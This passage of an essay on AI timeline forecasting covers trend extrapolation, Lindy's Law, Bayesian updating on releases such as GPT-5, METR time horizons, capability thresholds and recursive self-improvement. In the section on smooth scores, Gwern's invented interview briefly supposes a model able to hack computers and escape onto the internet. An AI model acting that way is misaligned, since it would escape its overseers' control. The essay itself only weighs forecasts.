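In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, accuses people who extend AI trends of forgetting that growth has limits. He calls this the "trillion pound baby fallacy". A 7.5-pound baby may double its weight in four months, but if it kept doubling at that rate, it would weigh a trillion pounds at the age of twelve.

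In his response to excitement over METR's latest time-horizon chart, Marcus lists several things that might end the trend, besides his doubts about reliability. Developers may run short of energy or chips. They may be building tools too narrowly around the software tasks in the tests, and methods that work where a computer can check the answer may not work on less formal problems. Current approaches may be unable to fix some weaknesses, such as hallucination.

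He is certain that horizons will not keep doubling until they reach 580 times the age of the universe, a figure he takes from an online joke. That would take about 52 doublings from 16 hours, but a month of human work is only about 3.4 doublings away, and a working year of 2,000 hours about seven. The impossibility of 52 more doublings is almost no evidence about whether the next three will happen. We know a baby's growth will slow because we have seen how large adults are, but we have not seen the limits of AI.

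A sceptical commenter on *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* argues that nobody should extend a trend without explaining what causes it and whether the cause will last. This standard is too strict, because someone who can't explain a trend still has to give some probability to its continuing, and that probability should rarely be zero.

Scott Alexander, who wrote *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* in the same month, agrees that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, or sigmoid, but he objects that people assume this will happen just when they happen to be looking. His top example of this mistake is the University of Pennsylvania preprint that fitted an S-curve to METR's data.

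The preprint *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve to the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art up to November 2025. The curve passed its midpoint, where growth begins to slow, in June 2025. Its average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the S-curve, because METR did not fit its line to minimise that error. The comparison also measures errors in minutes, so a few recent models dominate the result, whereas METR fitted its line on a logarithmic scale.

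They also tried a model that multiplied two S-curves, one for basic language ability and one for reasoning. It put the first midpoint in November 2024 and the second in June 2026, and it stayed close to METR's seven-month exponential until July 2026. Actual results soon exceeded both models, since the 12-hour horizon of February 2026 was above even the seven-month line. Alexander is a little unfair to them, though. Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile the existing forecasts were. They said that they were not offering a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth was plausible.

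The failure of their S-curve does not rule out a later one, because an S-curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential at first. Two doublings before its midpoint, it is at 80% of the exponential's value, and at the midpoint it is at half. That gap is one doubling, about the usual error in a METR measurement, so a trend could be at its midpoint and still look exponential. Two doublings later, the S-curve would be at a fifth of the exponential's value, and the gap would be hard to miss. An on-trend release is therefore good evidence against a plateau that should already be visible, but very weak evidence against one that would begin next year.

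For trends whose causes nobody fully understands, Alexander falls back on Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that a process will probably last about as long again as it already has. If the current era of AI began in 2019, it has lasted seven years and might last another seven. He puts the chance that it ends within two years at 22%. This follows from

P(lasting at least m more years) = n / (n + m)

where n is the number of years so far. With n = 7 and m = 2, the chance of survival is 7/9, or 78%. Laplace's rule gives the same formula as the periods between checks become very short, so Lindy's Law also ignores what people know about causes. Alexander calls the seven further years an average, but on this formula they are the median. The average is infinite, because the formula leaves too much room for extremely long runs.

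The result also depends on when the trend began. The chance of a break within two years is 18% if the trend is dated from 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer design used in today's language models. It is 50% for the faster pace that began in 2024.

Lindy's Law gives a rough estimate of how much each continuation should raise a forecast. A trend that began in 2019 has a 7/11 chance, or 64%, of lasting from 2026 to 2030. After one more year on trend, its chance of lasting to 2030 is 8/11, or 73%. Suppose a forecaster thinks transformative AI can arrive by 2030 only if the trend lasts, and that it has a 50% chance of arriving if the trend does. A year on trend would raise her forecast from 32% to 36%. If she saw three on-trend releases that year, each would account for about 1.5 percentage points of the increase.

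Marcus might reply that language models will not lead to AGI however long their trend lasts, because AGI needs a different approach. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, also by Alexander, applies Lindy's Law to this objection. The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for something equally revolutionary is another nine years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. For a change as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the median wait is sixteen years, with a 25% chance that it comes within about five. Someone who thinks AGI needs such a change should still see a substantial chance that it arrives in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

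Alexander also expects that if language models stop improving, a new approach will take over and progress will continue at the same rate. Laboratories have little reason to gamble on alternatives while scaling works, and they already have the computing power to develop one quickly if scaling stops working. Like Gwern, Alexander sees progress as a stack of S-curves, but he is more confident about the next one. His own example of the airspeed record shows how this expectation could fail. Successive types of engine kept raising the record until it reached about 3,500 kilometres an hour, and then nobody had enough reason to pay for the next type. Ge and colleagues leave open whether AI will get another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and say that only knowledge of the field can settle the question.

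Under Lindy's Law, an uneventful year can also delay the forecast of someone who thinks AGI needs a new approach. In 2026, the law gives her a median date of 2035 for something as revolutionary as the transformer. If language models stay on trend for another year and no such approach appears, the median wait grows from nine years to ten, and the date moves to 2037. She could avoid that delay only by taking the on-trend year as a sign that AGI might not need a new approach.

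## The view that the update depends on what the forecaster expected

A release that matches the trend line can move one forecaster's date earlier and another's later. In spring 2025, in a LessWrong discussion of METR's first time-horizon paper, which put the doubling time at seven months since 2019 and perhaps four since 2024, a commenter who appears to be Eli Lifland said that readers should respond according to what they had believed beforehand. Lifland had helped to build the timelines model for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research within a few years. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo had given 50% to AGI by 2027 and, in Lifland's view, was right to lower that a little. Lifland was at 20 to 25% and expected to stay about the same. He thought someone at 10% or less should probably go higher.

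Another reply in the discussion appealed to conservation of expected evidence. METR had estimated that AI was five years away from completing month-long software tasks, or two and a half at the recent pace. Readers who would have lengthened their timelines if the estimate had been 20 years should therefore shorten them. But someone who had expected even faster progress could reasonably lengthen theirs. One reader shortened their timeline after seeing early results that showed only the recent pace, then reversed most of the change after seeing the longer trend.

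### Three forecasters and one release

A simple example with invented numbers shows how Lifland's advice follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose AI progress is stalling, steady or accelerating. The next leading model has a 20% chance of landing on trend if progress is stalling, 70% if it is steady and 30% if it is accelerating. The chance of transformative AI by 2030 is 2% if progress is stalling, 20% if it is steady and 70% if it is accelerating. Three forecasters accept these numbers and disagree only about which kind of progress is under way.

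The sceptic gives 60% to stalling, 30% to steady progress and 10% to acceleration. Her chance of transformative AI by 2030 is therefore

0.6 × 2% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.1 × 70% = 14.2%

She expects an on-trend release with probability 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.36. After seeing one, she uses Bayes' rule to lower her weight on stalling to 0.12/0.36, or 33%, and raise her weight on steady progress to 0.21/0.36, or 58%. Her forecast rises to 18.2%. The table gives the same calculation for a trend follower and for an accelerationist, which here means only someone who expects progress to speed up.

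| Forecaster | Stalling / steady / accelerating, before | The same weights after an on-trend release | Arrival by 2030, before | Arrival by 2030, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 60 / 30 / 10 | 33 / 58 / 8 | 14.2% | 18.2% |
| Trend follower | 10 / 80 / 10 | 3 / 92 / 5 | 23.2% | 21.9% |
| Accelerationist | 10 / 40 / 50 | 4 / 62 / 33 | 43.2% | 35.9% |

Stalling and acceleration lose weight in every row because an on-trend release was less likely under either of them than under steady progress. The model would probably have fallen below the trend line if progress had been stalling and above it if progress had been accelerating. The sceptic's forecast rises and the accelerationist's falls, so the gap between them shrinks from 29 points to about 18. If two more on-trend releases follow and each counts as independent evidence, the three forecasts become 20.4%, 20.4% and 24.4%, approaching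 the 20% figure for steady progress.

The trend follower's forecast falls slightly even though the release confirmed what she expected. Shifting one percentage point of weight from acceleration to steady progress lowers a forecast by half a point, while shifting one from stalling to steady progress raises it by less than a fifth of a point. Someone who gives 20% to stalling and 10% to acceleration would start at 21.4% and stay there, because the two effects cancel. That 21.4% is within the range in which Lifland saw no reason to move, though his figures were for AGI by 2027.

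The accelerationist's seven-point fall is consistent with conservation of expected evidence, which requires her current forecast to equal the probability-weighted average of her possible later forecasts. Suppose the model had a 65% chance of landing above trend if progress is accelerating, 15% if it is steady and 5% if it is stalling, with the probability not assigned to above-trend or on-trend results going to below-trend ones. Before the release, she saw a 39% chance of an above-trend result, which would have raised her forecast to 61%, and a 16% chance of a below-trend result, which would have cut it to 19%. She saw a 45% chance of the on-trend result that lowered it to about 36%. The weighted average of these three forecasts is her original 43.2%.

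The three forecasters converge only because they agree about how likely an on-trend score is under each kind of progress. Suppose the sceptic thinks developers can keep test scores rising by training for the tests, even if AI is making little real progress. She might then give an on-trend score the same 70% chance under stalling as under steady progress. In that case the release lowers her forecast from 14.2% to 10.8%, because it is evidence only against acceleration.

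The accelerationist can similarly avoid lowering her forecast if she thinks that acceleration is too recent or too slight to show up. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* gives this view some support. It reanalyses METR's task results and finds that four growth curves fit them equally well but lead to different dates. The horizon would reach 125 years between mid-2031 and late 2033 with steady exponential growth, and between mid-2028 and early 2032 on one of the accelerating curves. If she gives an on-trend release a 60% chance under acceleration instead of 30%, her forecast rises from 43.2% to 44.4%. The direction of an update therefore depends on how likely a forecaster thinks the release is under each hypothesis, as well as on how much weight she gave each hypothesis.

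### The release of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and METR measured its 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, with an interval from one hour to four and a half. The previous best was 1 hour 50 minutes, for xAI's Grok 4, and OpenAI's o3 had reached 1 hour 32 minutes in April. When METR remeasured GPT-5 on a larger set of tasks in January 2026, its horizon was 3 hours 34 minutes. The correction of March 2026 then lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The original figure is fairer for judging forecasts made in 2025, since those forecasts were about the original tasks.

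At least two forecasters had predicted GPT-5's time horizon before METR reported its measurement. Wildeford reports in *GPT-5* that his model predicted 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% range from 1.4 to 4.4 hours. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had given a median of 2 hours 45 minutes in July. He started from o3's time horizon of an hour and a half, allowed one doubling for the four months since its release, and lowered the estimate slightly because early reports about GPT-5 were modest. METR's result was below both medians but well within the margin of error. Excluding runs that failed for spurious reasons would have raised it to 2 hours 41 minutes.

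The public judged GPT-5 very differently. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that the model was exactly on trend but was "a massive flop" in the public imagination. Many people had hoped for a leap like those of GPT-3 and GPT-4. Newport, in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, reports that within days more than 4,000 ChatGPT users signed a petition to bring back the previous model, GPT-4o. Gary Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming."

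Anyone who had expected a leap was right to be disappointed and to push their timeline back. But Newport also asked whether AI might stop improving much for a while, and GPT-5's scores did not support that idea. In the three-way example, a disappointed accelerationist shifts probability from a leap to steady progress, and her probability of a stall falls from 10% to 4%. Many people seem to have gone straight from expecting a leap to expecting a plateau, although an on-trend score is evidence against both.

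Newport had other evidence. In his account, GPT-3 and GPT-4 had improved through pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, but scaling up pretraining brought diminishing returns after GPT-4. Developers then turned to refining pretrained models for particular kinds of task, which produced narrower gains. Wildeford and Greenblatt also suspected that OpenAI had not built GPT-5 on a much better pretrained model, and that this was evidence about the returns from pretraining. But the time horizon had kept growing, so Newport's argument also depended on the claim that higher scores no longer made models much more useful. Marcus told him that he didn't hear many companies saying the 2025 models were much more useful. Newport's claim looked much weaker by December, when, according to Wiblin, tens of thousands of programmers were saying that AI agents had become good enough to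 take on significant projects.

Wildeford said that GPT-5 was disappointing only to people with unrealistic expectations. His median date for AGI stayed at 2033, but he concluded from the release that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked, would not produce very rapid progress. A demonstration of o3 in December 2024 had led some people to think that developers could scale up reinforcement learning extremely quickly. Wildeford argued that if they were right, GPT-5 should have been a large advance. He could consistently rule out such rapid progress and keep his median if he had already thought it unlikely or had also become more confident that progress would not stall.

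One of his readers proposed that, as a general rule, an on-trend release should leave a forecaster's average arrival date unchanged and reduce the uncertainty around it. Since the average is usually later than the median, the reader expected the median to move slightly later, towards the average. That can happen, but the average stays the same only if the early and late possibilities that lose weight balance each other. Suppose the trend follower in the example expects transformative AI in 2028 if progress is accelerating, 2033 if it is steady and 2060 if it is stalling. An on-trend release leaves her median at 2033 but brings her average forward by about a year and a half, because the very late date has become less likely. Her chance of arrival by 2030 falls from 10% to 5%.

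### Greenblatt's longer timeline

In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt updated his forecast of when AI research and development would be fully automated. At the start of 2025, he had given this a 25% chance of happening by the start of 2029 and a 50% chance by the start of 2033. In August, he lowered these figures to about 15% and 45%.

Greenblatt moved his forecast later even though progress in 2025 had been fast by most standards, because he had given weight to even faster progress. He estimated that horizons had doubled every 135 days so far that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days over the longer run. He saw room for a further speedup because developers had spent relatively little computing power on reinforcement learning and could increase it quickly. OpenAI also might not yet have tried hard to use it for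 software work, and larger pretraining runs that had previously gone wrong might start to succeed. If all this had worked out, he thought, the best models might have had eight-hour horizons by August, but GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours.

He also noticed that most of the year's extra speed could have come from a single jump with o3, followed by a return to the older pace. GPT-5's result fits this reading. Four months of growth from o3's 92 minutes gives 184 minutes if the horizon doubles every four months and about 137 if it doubles every seven, and GPT-5 scored 137. METR's errors are too large for one model to show which pace is right, but the result didn't support the expectation of a further acceleration.

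Greenblatt expected a doubling time of around 170 days for the next two years. At that pace, models would need about four more years to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time. He gave a 25% chance of reaching that level by the start of 2028, which would require a doubling every 96 days. He also expected a substantial delay between that level and full automation, so he considered full automation by 2029 even less likely.

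He acknowledged an argument for updating in the opposite direction. Progress on or above trend in 2025 was evidence that AI had not reached the top of an S-curve soon after GPT-4. That should have made him more confident that the trend would continue into the early 2030s, which would raise the chance of automation by 2033. He accepted the argument but thought the absence of a burst of very fast progress mattered more.

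His figures show both effects. His chance of automation before 2029 fell ten points, from 25% to 15%. Five of those points went to the next four years, raising their share from 25% to 30%, and the other five went to later dates. Roughly the same thing happens to the accelerationist in the example, since someone who expected steady progress could easily put automation after 2033. The update was also smaller than it may sound, because under Bayes' rule it means treating the evidence of those eight months as about half as likely if automation was coming before 2029 as if it wasn't.

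A reader of the Redwood Research post asked whether Greenblatt had overreacted to a single model. The reader suggested that OpenAI might have wanted GPT-5 to be cheap to run, to put pressure on Anthropic's prices or to avoid alarming the public, while it continued to develop better models. Greenblatt replied that most of the update had not come from GPT-5, whose release only prompted him to write up his views on the year. His July note supports this. Before GPT-5 was available, he had already cited several pieces of evidence against very fast progress, including two Anthropic models that fell somewhat short of expectations and the lack of anything from OpenAI much better than o3 at software work.

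The reader still had a point about GPT-5. If OpenAI released a small model for commercial reasons, an on-trend score would be fairly likely even if the underlying technology was accelerating. The score would then be little reason to give up on acceleration, as with the accelerationist who changes 30% to 60%.

Other readers of *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* on LessWrong reacted to GPT-5 differently. One shortened their timeline because they thought its modest improvement would encourage more companies to compete for the lead, bringing in more money. Another had believed that language models could not lead to AGI, but began to think they might after seeing how well GPT-5 did at hacking. A third warned against relying so heavily on METR's data. None of these reactions is an error under the view that updates depend on expectations, because each reader was using GPT-5 to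 answer a different question.

Greenblatt's forecast has since returned to where it began. In November 2025, he was still sceptical of the shortest timelines, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 about a 6% chance. In the spring of 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reported that he had raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to perhaps 26%. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both performed well above his expectations. Those two alone would not have changed his forecast much, since some models are bound to be larger jumps than others, but Opus 4.6 exceeded his expectations again.

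He had also underestimated how much better AI would be at software tasks that need few new ideas and whose results a computer can check easily. He had expected time horizons on these tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's, and now thought they were around 20 times as long. He had seen AI systems complete projects of this kind that would take people months or years.

The return to about 25% does not show that the August update was wrong, since he was responding to what he knew at the time. By the rule for expected movement, a forecaster who starts at 25% should expect squared changes that add up to 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19, before the question is settled. His fall of ten points and rise of eleven add only about 0.02 to that total, so they are no sign of unusual volatility.

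### Whether the view can justify any reaction

If the same release can properly move a forecast up, down or not at all, a forecaster can choose a prior that justifies the reaction she wants. People rarely do this deliberately, but most results make it possible. In October 2025, METR reported a time horizon of 113 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, shorter than GPT-5's. A LessWrong user said this confirmed their prediction that exponential growth would soon turn into an S-curve, while admitting that it was one data point and that they might soon be wrong. Four months later, the longest horizon was about 12 hours.

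GPT-5 prompted a similar argument about *AI 2027*. A critic thought that GPT-5's time horizon of 25 minutes at 80% success was strong evidence against the scenario's accelerating curve, which reached four hours by the end of 2025. One of the forecasters agreed that progress seemed slower than in the scenario, but said that the published curve was a simplified version of the model and that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the original. To support this, he compared GPT-5's score with simulated paths that he had selected because they accelerated and produced a superhuman coder in 2027. The comparison shows that such a path could pass close to the score. But the size of the update depends on how much less often accelerating paths do so than slower ones, which can't be determined from the accelerating paths alone.

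Forecasters can avoid this problem by writing down their expectations before the release. A full version would list each hypothesis, its weight, the scores it predicts and the forecast that follows if it is true. Once the scores are out, Bayes' rule determines the new forecast. In a shorter version, the accelerationist could write that her forecast will be 61% after a result above trend, 36% after one on trend and 19% after one below, along with the chance she gives to each result. If the average of the three forecasts, weighted by those chances, differs from her current forecast, her numbers are inconsistent and she can correct them before the release.

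Greenblatt's July note came fairly close to this. He gave a median for GPT-5 and treated anything over six hours as far above trend. He thought a result below trend would make a strong case against unusually fast progress in 2025 and 2026, but warned that a model slightly below trend would be hard to recognise. He also worried that he was relying on old beliefs, and planned to review his timeline two to six weeks after the release. But he did not write down what his figure for 2029 would become after each result, so nobody can check whether it should have ended up at 15%.

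Published assumptions also let other people check an update. In the comments on *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, Greenblatt gave early 2031 as his median for full automation. A reader used the numbers in his August post to calculate that the newer METR trend would make AI able to do month-long tasks at 80% success only about six months sooner, which explained about a quarter of the roughly two years by which Greenblatt's median had moved. Greenblatt answered that he now also expected AI to speed up its own development more, and horizons to start growing faster than exponentially at an earlier point. He later said that his first summary of his views had not been very accurate.

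Kokotajlo and Lifland's update shows why forecasters should record their own expectations as well as the trend line. Both had assumed that horizons were doubling every five and a half months. New models then matched the trend since 2024, which was faster than they had assumed, so they cut their estimates to four months and four and a half months respectively. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than give up AI for that work, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

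Sceptics can do the same. In one LessWrong discussion, a forecaster with short timelines agreed that he would lengthen them significantly if horizons fell behind METR's trend, and his opponent said that a continued trend would make them very worried that AGI was near. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, which criticised people for basing short timelines on straight lines on graphs, now carries a 2026 note in which its author admits they were apparently wrong. Greenblatt also wanted Anthropic to be more specific, because its prediction for early 2027 included no earlier milestones that people could use to test it.

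Writing down expectations cannot help with possibilities that nobody thought of. Greenblatt's predictions for METR's tasks would not have warned him about the much longer horizons on easily checked work. And if forecasters see only the models that companies release, they can all converge on the wrong hypothesis. In November 2026, METR reported on 11 weeks of research with Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times), according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*.

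Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue for a steady rate of progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview. The unreleased models made that reading untenable. A forecaster who had stopped expecting acceleration because the public models stayed on trend would have had to reverse much of that update.

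Zvi, a blogger who follows AI closely, says Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Zvi thinks anyone who made a large update after METR's report must have made a mistake before it, and in *Quickly, There's No Time* he describes many of the new forecasts as corrections of an earlier failure to update. The limit on predictable updates supports part of this, because a forecaster whose probability doubled after the report can have given its finding at most a 50% chance. Whether that was a mistake depends on what she could have known. Zvi thinks OpenAI's and Anthropic's earlier statements about their own pace were enough, but outsiders had some reason to discount what companies say about themselves. Zvi also reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration.

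## The view that the level reached matters even when the rate is unchanged

GPT-6 Astra barely moved Epoch's trend line. Epoch's page on the model lists its ECI score as 167, one point higher than in Lee's comparison. GPT-5 scored 150 thirteen months earlier, so the increase was about 16 points a year, close to the 14 a year that Epoch had measured since September 2024. A forecaster who cares only about the rate could treat Astra as the result of an ordinary year of progress.

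Scores on individual tests changed far more. When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. In September, Astra scored 62.7% with the neutral version of the testing software. Epoch declared FrontierMath Tier 4 saturated, meaning its problems are now too easy to tell the strongest models apart. Some forecasters think results like these matter for timelines even when the index stays on its line, because the slope measures how fast models improve, not what the newest one can do.

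### Smooth scores and sudden abilities

Gwern made this argument about GPT-3 in the 2021 thread where Barnett had charted scores on Penn Treebank. Those scores measure how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. Gwern accepted that the scores fell steadily but thought nobody could work out a model's abilities from them. He wrote that nothing about a score of 0.80 shows that a model becomes useful there, when one at 0.90 is largely useless and one at 0.95 is a toy. OpenAI's researchers had faith in larger models, but they could not have said in 2015 that interesting behaviour would begin at about a billion parameters.

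He also invented an interview with a forecaster who extends the error line. The forecaster can predict only the next value of the error. He can't say at what score a model could hack computers and escape onto the internet, when models will pass well-known tests of language understanding, or how much money the next small improvement would earn.

Yudkowsky agreed with Gwern. He said people want to know when humans will land on the moon, and they can't work that out from a smooth trend in brain size over the past million years. Someone who had watched AI develop on several other planets could say where on the smooth lines the important events lie, but we have seen it develop on only one. He gave the example of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who correctly forecast that a $10 million supercomputer would have roughly the computing power of a human brain by about 2010, but couldn't derive a date for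 AGI from that forecast.

Barnett doubted that abilities jump as often as this suggests. Researchers study how prediction error relates to performance on particular tasks, and in Google's paper on one of its chatbots, ratings of how sensible and specific the replies were rose almost in a straight line as the error fell. He accepted that arithmetic might be an exception, but expected exceptions to be much harder to find than abilities that improve smoothly. He also found it a little suspicious that the abilities said to jump were the ones that are hard to measure. Barnett said that if Yudkowsky really expected jumps, he should name an ability, predict a jump and offer a bet.

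Christiano made a similar challenge. He was willing to predict how many jobs AI would do, how much people would pay for it and how it would score on benchmarks, and Yudkowsky could propose other measures if he preferred. Yudkowsky answered that the right milestones are hard to define in advance, although people recognise them easily afterwards. That may be true, but it makes his view hard to test.

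Another participant explained how both sides could be right about arithmetic. The ability may improve smoothly with model size, but developers increase that size in large steps, so a single new model can land halfway up the curve, as GPT-3 did.

The formula behind the ECI shows how a steady index can produce a sudden change in one test. Epoch assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

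where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise as capability approaches and passes the difficulty. Suppose the index rose by eight points, half a year's progress at 16 points a year, while the best score on some test went from 0.5% to 62.7%. That fixes α for the test at about 0.73 per point. The table compares it with a test on which α is half as large.

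| Points gained on the index | Score on the steeper test | Score on the shallower test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 8% | 2% |
| 8 | 63% | 8% |
| 12 | 97% | 28% |

The index rises by the same four points in every row. On the steeper test, the first four-point rise adds 8 percentage points to the score and the next adds 54. A forecaster who saw only the first score of 0.5% could not have known which column to expect, because one very low score doesn't show how steep the test is. She could have made a good prediction after seeing a few scores in the middle of the range, which supports Barnett, but by then models would already have much of the ability she wanted to predict.

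Converting the index into hours of work also leaves a lot of room for error. Epoch's rule of thumb is that five more points on the ECI correspond to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, a September 2026 guest essay by the futurist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam, uses the rule to estimate that Astra would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person around 11 hours. But the same index score gives about four and a half hours if we start from the 25 minutes that METR first measured for GPT-5 at 80% success and add 17 points, or 3.4 doublings.

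A trend line can date an event well when forecasters know what score the event requires. Go programs are rated on the same scale as human players, so forecasters could extend the trend to the best professionals' rating to estimate when programs would begin to beat them. Nobody knows what score AI will need to run a research project from start to finish. The crossing-date formula, which leaves the date unchanged after an on-trend release, assumes that this threshold is known. If it isn't, each release also tests whether the level just reached is high enough.

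Suppose that in August 2025, with the best model at 150, a forecaster thinks AI will be able to run such projects at an index score of 160, 170, 180 or 190, and gives each a 25% chance. She is certain that the index will rise by 16 points a year. The four possible dates are March 2026, November 2026, June 2027 and February 2028, and their average is about the start of March 2027. A model then reaches 160 on schedule. If it can run the projects, the event has arrived eleven months before her average date. If it can't, she rules out 160, and the average of the other three dates is in June 2027, almost four months later than before. In both cases the model is on trend and her estimate of the rate stays the same.

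By conservation of expected evidence, if seeing a new ability would shorten timelines, not seeing it should lengthen them. Some people therefore shorten their timelines too much, because they count impressive new abilities and ignore the ones that failed to appear.

Smooth trend lines are still useful to someone who doesn't know the thresholds. One participant in the thread compared them with Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. People couldn't tell from the law which density would make a smartphone possible, but those who trusted it had good reason to expect many more surprises of that kind.

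### Good enough to use

A small gain in reliability can change how people work, even if the model has no new abilities. The best-known example is Claude Opus 4.5, released by Anthropic in November 2025. A LessWrong commenter estimated how early it was by starting from Claude Opus 4 and assuming that Opus models improved as fast as Anthropic's Sonnet models had. Opus 4.5 was about 1.3 months ahead of schedule on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and about a week behind on a version of SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software. It was four and a half months ahead on METR's 50% time horizon but a month behind on the 80% horizon. The commenter's best guess was that the model was about a month early overall.

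Programmers reacted as if much more had changed. In October 2025, the well-known programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" and thought they would take another decade to work. Two months later, as Wiblin recounts, Karpathy said he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer" and compared the effect on his profession to a magnitude-9 earthquake. Other programmers posted whole games and apps that Claude had built from one short instruction, working independently for 10 or 20 hours.

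Wiblin was surprised too. Critics had said that agents would stay unreliable until developers enabled them to keep learning on the job or made some other major change to their design. As far as he could tell, there had been no progress on either. The best explanation he knows is that more data and computing power made agents less likely to make a mistake at each step of a long task, until handing over a well-specified task became faster than attempting it oneself.

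A worked example shows why that can happen quite suddenly. Suppose a programmer can do a job herself in ten hours, or spend five hours explaining it to an agent and checking the result. If the agent fails, she still has to do the job. When the agent succeeds with probability s, delegating takes an average of

5 + (1 − s) × 10 hours

which is less than ten only if s is above 50%. Now suppose the job has 100 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the job with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so delegating takes 11.3 hours. At 99.5% per step, it completes the job 61% of the time, and delegating takes 8.9 hours. Half a percentage point of reliability has changed what she should do. Many programmers with similar jobs would reach that point within a few months of each other, even if the agents had improved at a constant rate for years.

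Market data suggest that the change went beyond excited posts. The cost of a given amount of computing power had fallen by about 30% a year over the previous ten years, but Wiblin reports that the rental price of the H100, a chip from 2022, rose by 50% between December 2025 and July 2026. He thinks the usefulness of AI was growing faster than the supply of chips. Anthropic's revenue reached an annualised $47 billion in May 2026, after growing for five and a half months at a rate that would multiply it by 85 in a year. That growth partly reflects Anthropic's success against its rivals. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the company's growth might slow to that of the whole field now that it has caught up with OpenAI.

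Wiblin says that "maybe the only surprise was that we were so taken aback by this". The ECI had been rising two to three times faster since reasoning models arrived, and developers had made coding agents their top priority. Yet people had spent the autumn predicting that progress was about to stop.

He is right about the people who expected a stall. But someone who had followed the ECI closely could still have been surprised, because the index did not show at what level agents would start saving programmers time. Karpathy's ten-year estimate rested partly on a belief about what agents still lacked. Opus 4.5 was good evidence against that belief, and would have been even if its score had been exactly on the trend line. This gave Karpathy a reason to shorten his timeline for useful agents that a forecaster without that belief did not have.

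Astra may have crossed a similar threshold among AI researchers. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart of its median researcher's daily spending on coding agents. Spending rose from close to zero in February 2026 to about $150 in early July and roughly $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the steep rise began when employees got access to the model that OpenAI later released as Astra. But spending measures how much the researchers used the agents, and they could have quadrupled it without getting four times as much done.

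Other kinds of work are still below the threshold. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, put AI models in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. Both function, and the café's manager hired two baristas and arranged the electricity and broadband. But the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months, and the shop's fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three. Wiblin says that if the businesses began to make a profit and compete with human managers, it would be a really big update for him towards AI that can do entire jobs. A slightly smaller loss would presumably mean much less to him, even if achieving it required the same amount of technical progress.

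Forecasters also have to ask whether the threshold a model has crossed is the one in their forecast. In September 2026, the economics blogger Noah Smith wrote on noahpinion that AGI "is certainly here", yet "the world remains much the same." Few forecasters would accept the first claim. For those who do, it counts against short timelines for transformative AI, since the level they expected to transform society has arrived without doing so. They might reply that businesses need time to adapt, in which case their forecast used the right threshold but allowed too little time for the effects to follow.

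### Effects on the later rate

If researchers use a new model to work faster, it could also help speed up later progress, even if the model itself was on trend. A forecaster who waited for the trend to steepen would then react late.

Many people call this recursive self-improvement, or RSI, a term they use for anything from ordinary help with research to a runaway process. Tom Cunningham and eight other economists avoid it in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). In a summary that METR (2026) published, two of them say they focus on how strong the feedback is and whether it is strong enough to make acceleration self-sustaining. The most uncertain part of their model is how much a more capable AI speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. Acceleration could fizzle out if developers ran short of data or computing power for experiments, or if AI became good at research without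 improving much at anything else. The two economists don't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They describe their numerical estimates as a loose first draft.

A simpler calculation shows what the feedback has to overcome. Suppose each generation of models makes research m times faster, while the next equal gain in capability needs d times as much research, because researchers have already made the easy discoveries. If one generation takes 12 months, the next takes

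12 × d/m months

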